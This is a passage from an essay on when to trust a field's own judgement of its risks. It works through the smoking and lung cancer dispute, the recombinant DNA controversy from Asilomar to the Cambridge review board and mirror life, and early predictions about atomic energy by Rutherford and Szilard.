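In 1946, well before the tobacco campaign existed, Joseph Berkson of the Mayo Clinic showed that two unrelated conditions may seem linked among hospital patients, because either can bring a person to hospital. If smokers with lung cancer were more likely than non-smokers with lung cancer to enter hospital, a study like Doll and Hill's would exaggerate the danger of smoking.

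Doll and Hill had a partial answer. They had compared the smoking habits of patients with other conditions, such as other cancers, heart disease and stomach trouble, and found no significant differences between the groups. It would be odd if hospital admission distorted the figures for lung cancer alone. A better answer came from studies outside hospitals. By the mid-1950s researchers were asking large numbers of healthy people about smoking and then tracking deaths among them. In *The Case Against the Cigarette*, an article for *The Nation*, the epidemiologist Abraham Lilienfeld gives yearly lung cancer death rates of 12.8 per 100,000 for non-smokers and 127.2 for smokers.

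Berkson objected that the people in these studies were unusually healthy, so the way the researchers had recruited them might have created the difference between smokers and nonsmokers. He also found it suspicious that smokers died more often from so many different diseases, which made him question the method.

Ronald Fisher was harder to ignore, because he had invented much of modern statistics and was also a distinguished geneticist. He smoked a pipe and took a consultant's fee from British tobacco manufacturers, though he had spent most of his career quarrelling with other statisticians without being paid for it. In several letters and essays, including *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (Fisher, 1958), he argued that some people might inherit a constitution that made them both want to smoke and likely to get lung cancer. That would explain why smoking and cancer went together even if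 cigarettes were harmless.

Fisher obtained data on German twins and found that the smoking habits of identical twins differed markedly in about a quarter of pairs, compared with about half of fraternal pairs. Identical twins share all their genes, so heredity seemed to influence who smokes. But he had no comparable evidence that the same genes cause lung cancer.

Fisher's other argument came from Doll and Hill's figures. They had asked smokers whether they inhaled, and 61.6% of those with lung cancer said yes, against 67.2% of those without cancer. The odds ratio is about 0.78, so inhalers seemed slightly less likely to have the disease. Fisher asked why Doll and Hill had not also announced that inhaling prevented lung cancer.

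Doll and Hill had reported the anomaly openly. The difference disappeared when they compared lung cancer patients with all the other patients they had interviewed, but there was still no sign that inhaling was harmful, which is strange if smoke is the cause. They suggested waiting until someone knew the size of the particles carrying the harmful substance, since size would affect where the particles settle. Later studies found more lung cancer among people who inhaled. But in 1958 Fisher had a real objection, and he had found it by reading the evidence more carefully than most people who accepted it.

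### Cornfield's inequality

Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, answered the critics in 1959 with five colleagues, including Haenszel, Lilienfeld and Wynder. In *Smoking and lung cancer*, they argued that the excess risk among cigarette smokers was too great for some other agent to explain.

The argument can be put in a few lines. Let X be a hidden factor, such as a gene, that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. Let a be the proportion of smokers who have X, and b the proportion of non-smokers who have it. Suppose, as Fisher did, that smoking itself does nothing. Then the ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk is

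R = [1 + a(k − 1)] / [1 + b(k − 1)].

If k is very large, the 1 at the start of each bracket hardly matters, and R is close to a/b. For smaller k, the 1s bring R closer to 1, so R can never be greater than a/b. To explain a ninefold risk, the hidden factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

That is a lot to ask. If 10% of non-smokers have the gene, then at least 90% of smokers must have it. If 12% of non-smokers have it, the explanation fails, because 108% of smokers would need it. Even the 90% and 10% are not enough unless the gene is almost the only cause of lung cancer. With a gene that multiplies the risk fifty times, they give

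R = (1 + 0.9 × 49) / (1 + 0.1 × 49) = 45.1 / 5.9 ≈ 7.6,

which is still short of nine.

The problem is worse for heavy smokers. The epidemiologist Zwahlen, looking back on the paper, notes that their risk of lung cancer was about 60 times that of non-smokers. To explain this, Fisher's gene would have to be about 60 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers, so at most about one non-smoker in 60 could carry it. The twin data suggested that heredity had some influence on smoking, but far less than this.

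Cornfield's inequality shows how strong such a gene must be, but it does not prove that none exists. Anyone who proposes one then has the burden of finding it. The argument is much weaker for small risks. If smokers had only 1.3 times the risk of non-smokers, a hidden factor present in 40% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers might be enough to explain the difference.

Cornfield and colleagues also responded to Berkson. If recruiting unusually healthy people had created a false difference, they reasoned, that difference should have faded over the years as the subjects fell ill in the ordinary way. Zwahlen reports that the association was stronger in the later part of the study. As for the many diseases linked to smoking, Cornfield and colleagues saw no reason why one cause should have only one effect, since tobacco smoke contains many substances.

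Other evidence also counted against the genetic explanation. People who stopped smoking had lower death rates from lung cancer than those who continued, although quitting does not change a person's genes. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* mainly credits the trend over time with discrediting the explanation, because lung cancer had become common within a few decades, far too quickly for inheritance to account for it. Fisher died in 1962 without changing his mind. The most direct test came only in 1996, when a comparison of identical twins of whom only one smoked found more lung cancer among the smokers.

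In 1964 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* records that across seven follow-up studies, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. The committee set aside two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths, citing "major defects" in the research. The company had compared its own workers, who as a group smoked heavily, with the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job, and it did not know which of the workers smoked. These defects were a much better reason to reject the studies than the company's funding, because any reader could check them.

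The warning about cigarettes was true, and the reasons for rejecting it got worse over time. In 1950 a cautious doctor could fairly have waited for studies that began with healthy people. By 1959 those studies existed and Cornfield had answered the best remaining objection, so holding out took some stubbornness. After 1964 there was little excuse. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* notes that in 2003 British American Tobacco still described the mechanism as not "scientifically established".

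### How far the smoking case reaches

Smoking is an awkward example for people who distrust a field's reassurances, although it is their standard one. Cigarettes were a commercial product, and no scientific field had invented them or depended on them for its standing. The companies had to hire or court scientists to defend cigarettes. The people who gave the warning were also not outsiders in any strong sense. Doll worked for the Medical Research Council, Hill was a professor at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, and Graham was a leading American chest surgeon. The Royal College of Physicians endorsed their conclusion in 1962, only twelve years after the first large studies.

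If the field is medicine, its record is fairly good. Doctors resisted at first, partly from an honest prejudice against statistics, but changed their minds when better evidence arrived. If the field is the tobacco industry and its paid scientists, the record is terrible, but this is evidence about companies with a product to sell. It applies well to Kehoe, whose money came from the makers of leaded gasoline, but less well to a university physicist. Anyone who likens AI companies to tobacco companies still has to show which AI company researchers are in Kehoe's position.

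Dismissing a field's denial as worthless also doesn't make the warning any more likely to be true. CERN would probably have defended its collider whether or not it was safe, but a person who gave its assurances no weight for that reason would still have had no evidence of dangerous black holes.

### When suspicion falls on honest critics

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that nobody has a reliable way to identify which dissent deserves suppression. Motives are hard to know, and a person with bad motives may still be right. If scientists expect to be accused of working for industry when they criticize an accepted view, some will keep useful criticism to themselves.

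In 2015, Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a test that does not depend on motive. In their view, dissent damages science when four conditions are all met: wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, the dissenters would rather risk harm to the public than needless costs to producers, and the harm and the costs fall mostly on different people. The companies' studies of their own workers meet these conditions quite well. Fisher's essays arguably do not, because he broke no accepted standard of statistical reasoning.

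The requirement about standards is the test's weak point, because the majority decides what the standards are. In 1950 many doctors thought that a claim about the cause of a disease needed laboratory proof, and by that measure Doll and Hill were breaking the rules. The test would still have protected them, because nobody could accuse them of putting tobacco profits ahead of public health. It would have given less protection to a critic who happened to share the industry's conclusions.

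One such critic, Philip Burch, a medical physicist at Leeds, was still defending a genetic explanation of lung cancer in a book published in 1975. In *The Biology of Cancer*, a letter to the *British Journal of Cancer*, Burch (1977) wrote that recorded death rates had risen at about the same time in men and women, although women took up cigarettes some 30 years later. If that was right, it weakened the argument from the trend over time, which the Royal College had called its chief reason for rejecting the genetic theory.

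The journal had asked Julian Peto to review the book. In *The Biology of Cancer*, Peto (1976) wrote that Burch's attack on current methods would have to be taken very seriously if Burch was right about smoking, and then explained why he thought Burch was wrong. Better diagnosis had exaggerated the recorded rise, but would have done so for both sexes at the same time. The risk also grows as the fourth or fifth power of the years since a person began to smoke, so doubling the years multiplies it by 16 to 32. Comparing all men with all women in a given year therefore mixes people who had smoked for decades with people who had only just started. Burch complained that Peto had spent most of the review on part of one chapter out of twelve.

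## The case for letting outsiders judge: recombinant DNA

Burch and Peto disagreed about cigarettes but were trying to answer the same question, whereas in other disputes people disagree about which questions to ask. Anyone who assesses a risk has to decide which harms to look for, whose exposure to count and how much danger is acceptable. Specialists may make these choices without noticing that other people would choose differently.

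A third view of outside warnings is that the people who bear a risk should help define and judge it. On this view, a competent and honest field can still ask too narrow a question, even if it answers that question correctly.

The best-known evidence comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto their hills. Government scientists expected the caesium to bind to the soil and stay out of the grass, as it does in clay, so they at first restricted sheep sales for only three weeks. But the hills were acid peat, where plants kept taking up the caesium, and some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. The scientists also fenced sheep into test plots to see whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that sheep used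 to open hillsides would do badly in pens, which would spoil the results, and the scientists eventually abandoned the trial.

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, also sociologists, drew a narrower lesson in 2002. The farmers could correct the scientists because a lifetime with hill sheep had made them experts, though they had no formal qualifications. A shopper who bought the lamb also bore some of the risk, but could not have spotted the mistake. People who bear a risk have a claim to help decide whether to accept it, but they don't necessarily know how large it is.

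### From one experiment to a moratorium

Molecular biologists had to deal with both matters in the 1970s, when they learned to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. At Stanford, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus. His graduate student Janet Mertz wanted to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so that the bacteria would copy them. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) tells the story from records and interviews. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, for much of the dispute.

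SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and one of her teachers, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that bacteria carrying the tumour virus's genes might escape and grow in people. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 and no rise in cancer had appeared, which was some evidence against the danger. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn.

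He also arranged a meeting in January 1973 on the hazards of tumour viruses. Francis Black of Yale said there that the lives cancer research could save might far outweigh the loss of five or ten people. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, objected that those who died might have nothing to do with the experiments and would certainly have no share in the fame. This was a good moral argument for involving outsiders, though Watson later became one of the loudest opponents of restrictions.

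Meanwhile, the work was getting easier. In 1972 researchers found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA, leaving "sticky" ends that will join to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the enzyme to splice together plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Boyer described the results at a conference in June 1973, and the scientists there asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.

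The Academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 he and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was making plasmids that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other was joining the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. They also asked the NIH to draw up rules and called for an international meeting.

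The field's call for a pause was remarkable because nobody had shown that recombinant DNA had harmed anyone, and the people asking for the pause were among those whose work it would delay.

### Asilomar and what it left out

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Roughly 90 of those invited were American and 60 came from twelve other countries. Berg had the final say over who was invited. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. A few lawyers spoke.

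According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, David Baltimore of MIT opened the meeting by setting aside two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses of the technique. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had taught Mertz. When they asked him about the risks of hybrid organisms, he offered instead to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and they did not invite him.

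Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone. One signer was Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene, so ignorance of the science can hardly explain the letter. Participants received copies but did not formally discuss it.

The people in the room were also less expert than they looked. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked the panel on plasmids how many of its members had handled germs that could cause an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. They were insiders on joining DNA but at best adjacent experts on whether a bacterium could spread through a city.

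On the third evening the lawyers told the scientists about negligence, liability and the likelihood of government control. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to show that scientists could finish what they had begun. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later recollection that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". This was an unusual form of what Gieryn calls the protection of autonomy, because the scientists accepted restrictions in order to keep control of them.

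The next day they voted to resume work under safeguards, with some experiments still off limits. Only four or five people, including Cohen and Watson, voted against the final statement.

The NIH turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. These matched each type of experiment to a level of physical containment, from P1, the least restrictive, to P4. For some work they also required "biological containment," the use of bacteria or viruses unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. At a public hearing on the draft, Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist, pointed out that researchers who used the technique had a stake in the rules and suggested consulting a wider group. The NIH still published roughly what its scientific advisers had recommended. The guidelines applied to researchers who took federal money, but not to private companies.

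### The critics and the replies

Some of the strongest critics were distinguished scientists. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia whose measurements had helped Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA, argued in a 1976 letter to *Science* that nobody can recall a new form of life once it has escaped. He thought it absurd to choose a host that lives inside people. Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired biology at Caltech and had been at Asilomar, thought that bacteria and higher organisms had long evolved with little exchange of genes, and worried that crossing this barrier might have effects nobody could foresee. At Harvard, the Nobel laureate George Wald and the biologist Ruth Hubbard opposed the work on safety grounds.

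Molecular biologists gave some of these fears a proper rebuttal. Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist, answered Sinsheimer's point about evolution by noting that bacteria in the gut and in rotting carcasses have always lived among fragments of animal DNA. Some must have taken up that DNA, he argued, and if the resulting hybrids had any great advantage, they should already be common. This was a good reply to the claim that crossing the barrier was dangerous in itself, but a weaker one to worries about a gene that someone had chosen and arranged so that bacteria would use it.

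In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), critics objected to a plan to make human insulin in *E. coli*, because the bacteria might go on producing insulin in people's intestines. They recommended collecting more pancreases from pigs already on their way to slaughter, since pig insulin suited most diabetics. Microbiologists were the people to ask whether engineered bacteria could live in the gut, but a diabetic, a farmer or a taxpayer could also reasonably discuss whether anybody needed the bacteria to make insulin.

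Other replies were plain dismissals. Sidney Udenfriend, who directed the Roche Institute of Molecular Biology and sat on the NIH's advisory committee, feared "brush fires" if communities became involved. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in Science for the People's magazine, quotes him as warning that if non-scientists could question one area, "we'll open ourselves up to all kinds of things". He was defending the field's independence, and his remark gave no information about the bacteria.

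### The Cambridge citizens' board

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and announced a public meeting in the classified pages of a local newspaper without mentioning recombinant DNA. In June 1976 another paper ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", and one of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed it. Vellucci knew no molecular biology and had a long history of quarrelling with Harvard, including once proposing to pave over Harvard Yard for parking.

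Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes the hearings that followed. Mayor Vellucci asked whether a maximum-security laboratory in a sparsely populated area would be safer than this one in a crowded city. When a Harvard biochemist assured him it was safe, he recalled waking as a boy to find dead fish in the Charles River and asked about the sewers. He was not an expert on *E. coli*, but he knew that people living near factories had heard such assurances, and he asked about Cambridge's drains, which a molecular biologist might not have considered.

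The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous classes of experiment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Its nine members included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and two physicians, but no research scientists. They met for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony.

In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under rules stricter than the NIH's. It wanted laboratories to watch for escaping organisms and a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. It also asked the federal government to extend its rules to industry and to keep a register of laboratory workers to help detect illnesses that took years to appear. The city's ordinance prohibited experiments that needed P4 containment. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*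 records that the council adopted the board's proposals after Vellucci's total ban failed to pass.

Wald opposed the research and the biochemist Matthew Meselson supported it, but The Harvard Crimson reported that the board impressed them both. Their agreement is good evidence that the board understood the arguments, though it doesn't show that the board assessed the hazard correctly.

The board's best contribution was to notice people and places that the guidelines had neglected, such as private companies, technicians and patients with slow illnesses. It did not try to outguess bacteriologists about whether an epidemic was likely. This fits the distinction that Collins and Evans drew. Park and Thacher admit that the board depended on dissenting scientists to explain the other side and on an unusually good choice of members. A board that heard only one side, whether Harvard or its opponents,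 might have done much worse.

The rules hindered some research. Baltimore complained to MIT that they forbade experiments the NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere while their own was under construction. But the rules did not cripple the field, and the scientists who had warned of disaster if laypeople interfered were wrong on this point. The firm Biogen came to Cambridge in 1980 partly because the city had already debated the issue, while neighbouring towns might still do so. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no rules, but residents' opposition drove it away. By 1982 Vellucci was privately telling its chief executive that he would "roast" him at the hearing but wanted him in Cambridge. About ninety communities in the Boston area had passed rules on recombinant DNA by 2024, and the area has the densest cluster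 of biotechnology companies in the world.

### How the estimated hazard fell

To cause an epidemic, recombinant *E. coli* would have to escape, live in someone's gut or pass the new DNA to bacteria that could, and spread to other people. The foreign gene would also have to work in the bacteria carrying it and do harm. Evidence that any one of these steps is very unlikely lowers the estimated risk of every route that depends on it.

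Much of the reassuring evidence concerned whether the bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. Most laboratories used K-12, a strain taken from a patient at Stanford in the 1920s and grown in laboratories ever since. When people swallowed K-12 in British experiments, it usually disappeared within days and rarely passed plasmids to the bacteria already in the gut. Other researchers added genes from disease-causing bacteria to K-12 and still could not make it cause disease.

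Curtiss went further and bred a weakened form of K-12 called χ1776. It could not grow without chemicals that the gut does not adequately supply, and bile killed it. In 1974 he had sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions, but in 1977 he told Fredrickson that he thought foreign DNA in K-12 posed essentially no danger to people. His change of mind deserves more weight than Watson's because he had argued for more caution than most of his colleagues and had then spent years finding out how hard it was to keep these bacteria alive.

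Three meetings brought in people who knew about infection. A small group met at Bethesda, Maryland, in August 1976, and about 50 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the Falmouth meeting, reported unanimous agreement that laboratory work with inserted DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic strain. In January 1978, virologists at Ascot, in England, concluded that viral DNA in K-12 was no more dangerous than the virus it came from, and usually much less so.

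A discovery in 1977 helped too. Animal genes contain stretches that a cell must cut out of the gene's working copy before it can make a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so a random piece of animal DNA would seldom work in *E. coli*. Genes that scientists had prepared for bacteria to use, such as the one for insulin, were an exception.

The most direct test used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily. Working under high containment, a team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH put the virus's entire DNA into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. None of those mice became infected. The team did infect some mice by injecting DNA or bacterial viruses that carried two joined copies of the polyoma genome, but these were far less infectious than polyoma itself. The results, published in 1979, greatly weakened the kind of fear Pollack had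 raised in 1971. Critics could fairly reply that the team had tested only one virus and that a few results were positive.

### Did the field declare agreement too soon?

Susan Wright, a historian of science who had helped start the public debate at the University of Michigan, wrote a history of the controls on recombinant DNA, *Molecular Politics* (1994). She treated the dispute over hazards as a case of "closure", the ending of a technical controversy. She argued that a good deal of scientific uncertainty remained throughout, and that the controls fell when they did because of the interests of elite researchers and industry, along with political pressure for deregulation.

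Her evidence about Falmouth is the strongest part of the argument. In a 1986 article, she showed that the specialists had agreed about K-12 itself, but not about every way engineered DNA might do harm. Some participants complained that Gorbach's summary left out their worry about plasmids moving from K-12 into hardier bacteria. The meeting also did little to settle whether bacteria making a hormone or toxin might hurt a laboratory worker without starting an epidemic. Congress was then considering bills to regulate the research, and scientists who opposed the bills cited the narrow finding about K-12 as if it covered recombinant DNA in general. The full proceedings did not appear until the year after the meeting.

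Wright was correct that they overstated what Falmouth had established, but later experience strongly suggests that the hazard was not real. Laboratories worldwide have used the technique for half a century, in many organisms besides K-12, without producing the epidemics people feared.

The weight of that experience can be put roughly into numbers. If each experiment had an independent chance p of causing an outbreak, the chance of seeing none in N experiments would be

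(1 − p)ᴺ.

If each of N experiments independently has a probability p of causing an outbreak, the chance of seeing none falls below 5% once p is greater than about 3/N. A million experiments without an outbreak would be surprising if each carried a risk of more than about three in a million. This reasoning is much weaker for harms that nobody would notice. If a few laboratory workers developed cancer decades later, someone would need records like the register the Cambridge board wanted to be able to connect the cases.

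LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the danger. He thinks the meeting and the rules set research back by two or three years at most. That seems a reasonable delay for the sake of checking, although some of it occurred because there was no clear procedure for relaxing the guidelines when the evidence changed.

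### The patent

The field had a commercial interest that most people at Asilomar did not know about. In 1974 Niels Reimers, who licensed inventions for Stanford, read in the *New York Times* that bacteria might be used to make drugs, and persuaded Cohen to seek a patent. Cohen and Boyer both signed the July letter asking for a moratorium. In November, while the moratorium was in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique.

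Berg learned of the patent application before the conference. Yi reports that Berg worried about how it would affect the safety discussions if it became public, and that few researchers knew of it at the time. Cohen said that he would not profit personally and that the money should go to a university rather than private firms. He later argued that Stanford could use its licences to make companies follow the NIH guidelines. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976 to make products with the technique.

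Filing the patent application did not violate the moratorium, which covered only certain experiments, and it had no bearing on whether K-12 could survive in the gut. But the people deciding how soon research should resume ought to have known that two of the leading researchers were named on a patent application for the technique. Anyone who knew would have seen Cohen's vote at Asilomar differently.

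### The hazard and the closed agenda

The insiders were right about accidental epidemics, and by 1979 their reasons were mostly good. The original alarm turned out to be false, but it was sensible because Pollack had explained how the harm might happen and nobody could yet rule it out. Relaxing the laboratory rules as evidence accumulated was also justified. The NIH kept its advisory committee and broadened its membership in 1978, so the technical discussion continued.

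Closing the wider discussion was harder to justify. A narrow agenda at Asilomar was practical, since 150 biologists could not have settled the ethics of human genetic engineering in three and a half days, but that was a reason to hold another meeting with other people. Experiments on E. coli K-12 could not answer questions about weapons or ownership, and scientists had no special authority to decide that those questions could wait.

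The omission of weapons looks worst in hindsight. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning germ weapons, came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union had signed it but was already building a huge secret programme to engineer more dangerous germs. A public discussion at Asilomar would probably not have stopped the programme. Still, the participants focused on accidental hazards and left out the risk that governments would deliberately make bacteria dangerous.

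In *Money and murder*, an essay published in *Nature* in the meeting's fiftieth anniversary year, Cobb (2025) credits the meeting with safety rules that are still in force in the United States and have influenced rules worldwide, but he mainly writes about what he calls its "dark side". Scheffler's work on Boston suggests that the usual story of scientists regulating themselves is incomplete, because city councils and neighbours also shaped the rules under which the industry grew.

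### Mirror life

Biologists are now trying to handle another hazard before anyone has created it. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things use only one form of each. Natural DNA, for example, is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed.

Chemists already make mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because they last longer in the body. A whole mirror bacterium could be dangerous for a similar reason. Antibodies and other defences might not work well against it, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not recognise it. It could then spread through people, crops and wildlife.

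In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making mirror bacteria. Creating them had earlier been a long-term goal for several of these scientists, according to *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, a page on Astrobiology.com. Their warning deserves extra weight under Goldman's condition, since people who had hoped to create mirror bacteria would have been unlikely to call them dangerous without strong reasons.

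*Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be working towards a mirror organism and that experts think one is 10 to 30 years away. But the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make one is growing, and that further progress could allow a wider range of people to try. Laboratories have already built mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material.

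Researchers learned that K-12 was feeble by feeding it to people and animals, but they can't test a mirror bacterium that way without creating the organism they fear. They can test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, but the results would leave some doubt about a living mirror cell.

The scientists who warned about mirror life have asked policymakers, funders and others to help scrutinise the warning, and have held meetings in several countries. Hardly anyone defends making a mirror bacterium, but it is harder to decide which earlier steps to forbid, because the same chemistry might produce both new drugs and parts for a mirror cell. Several American funders have refused to support work aimed at mirror life. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

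## Can practitioners foresee what their field will make possible? Nuclear energy, 1933 to 1945

Experts estimate that mirror bacteria are 10 to 30 years away, but that depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. Most people will accept the estimate because it comes from those who know the chemistry. People who trust a field will say that its practitioners are still the best judges of what is coming, while sceptics will answer that practitioners may mistake what has worked so far for the limit of what can work.

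Nuclear physics is a good test because its leading figures made public predictions about atomic energy in the 1930s, and by August 1945 the public knew whether they were right.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cavendish Laboratory at Cambridge, spoke about atomic energy at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. People remember that he called it "moonshine", but the newspapers reported a narrower claim. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) reproduces the *New York Times* version, in which Rutherford said that anyone who thought we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. The London *Times* report, quoted in the blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011), shows that he was discussing beams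 of protons, which he called "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy".

He was right about the beams. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built a machine that fired protons at lithium. A proton that hit a lithium nucleus split it in two and released about 17 MeV (million electronvolts), much more than the proton carried. But only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. Even at only 20,000 electronvolts each, 100 million protons carry 2 million MeV, so the experimenters put in more than 100,000 times as much energy as they got back.

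A biography published in 1939 gives a bolder version of the speech, in which Rutherford says that nobody can control atomic energy well enough for it to be commercially valuable, and that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so". This was a prediction about every future method, and it was wrong.

The historian John Jenkin doubts that Rutherford believed his own dismissal of atomic energy. In Jenkin's account, summarised in *Advent calendar #23*, Rutherford knew that neutrons might succeed where protons had failed, and he played down atomic energy to postpone a terrible weapon. Some evidence supports this account. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford feared that people might release the energy of the nucleus before they had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he also told Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the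 country's defence.

Other evidence fits Jenkin's account less well. In a public lecture in January 1936, Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if somebody could find a cheap way to make them, which is an odd thing to announce if he was trying to hide a danger. In a private letter in 1922, he had told a friend that large-scale atomic disintegration would have happened long ago if it were feasible, and that he slept soundly. He was probably sincere about protons and unsure about neutrons. If Jenkin is right, the public could have learned nothing from Rutherford calling atomic energy moonshine, because he would have said it whether or not he expected a bomb.

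His colleagues disagreed with one another, so the answer a layperson got would have depended on which physicist they asked. Albert Einstein compared splitting atoms with a beam to shooting birds in the dark in a place with few birds. Niels Bohr, the Danish theorist, said in 1936 that useful nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned. But Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley thought the problem was only one of marksmanship, and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot used his 1935 Nobel lecture to predict explosive chain reactions.

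### Szilard and the chain reaction

Rutherford's speech annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin soon after Hitler came to power. Szilard had read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs destroying the world's great cities. Szilard said he thought of a way round the problem with beams while crossing a London street that autumn, though historians dispute the exact timing.

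A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. Suppose that a neutron enters a nucleus and makes it release more neutrons, and that on average k of these go on to do the same to other nuclei. After n rounds, one neutron has become

kⁿ.

If each reaction triggers an average of 0.9 more (k = 0.9), the chain dies out after an average of ten reactions, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If k is 2, then 80 rounds of doubling give 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's experimenters had to supply energy for every particle they fired, but with k above 1 a single neutron could in principle set off the whole lump.

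The arithmetic was correct, but Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved this way. When he visited Rutherford, he described a different chain reaction, in which alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements and the protons would then split lithium to make more alpha particles. Rutherford knew that nearly all the particles would miss at both steps. Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that he "was thrown out of Rutherford's office."

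In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on a chain reaction that used neutrons. He persuaded the British government to keep it secret, warning of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. The patent did not describe a bomb, however, and the reactor in it would not have worked. His favourite element was beryllium, which he hoped would give two neutrons for one:

⁹Be + n → ⁸Be + n + n.

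This reaction absorbs about 1.7 MeV rather than releasing energy. Szilard had thought beryllium was much less stable than it is, partly because physicists had the wrong mass for helium. He also proposed a chain in which carbon and beryllium would exchange single neutrons and bound pairs of neutrons, but such pairs do not hold together. He later hoped indium would work, but gave up on it in December 1938. An early draft of the patent had mentioned uranium and thorium as examples of elements unstable enough to break apart, but he cut the passage before the final version.

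### Should his colleagues have listened?

In 2014, Grace put this question to a historian of nuclear secrecy in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. Wellerstein said that physicists in 1934 had no good reason to think Szilard's idea workable, because Szilard was asking them to assume a kind of nuclear reaction nobody had seen, and no experiment supported his guesses about where to find it. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary", and thinks people see only the visionary because they ignore everything that was wrong in his patent.

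The physicists also had worse reasons. According to Weart's 1976 history of the affair, *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought that Szilard's chain reaction would not work, suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents, and found his talk of secrecy alien to science. The first reason answered his claim, and was correct for the reactions he was then considering, but the other two were objections to Szilard and his manners.

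Someone could also have thought Szilard was probably wrong and still paid for a test. He wanted about £2,000 to go through the elements one by one, and even a small chance of finding a new source of energy might have been worth that much. But Wellerstein doubts the search would have gone well. Szilard was a better theorist than experimenter, and he planned to start with elements far from uranium. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome, who were excellent experimenters, had been bombarding uranium with neutrons since 1934 and splitting it without realising. An earlier discovery also might not have made anyone safer, since it would have given Germany more time to build a bomb before the war.

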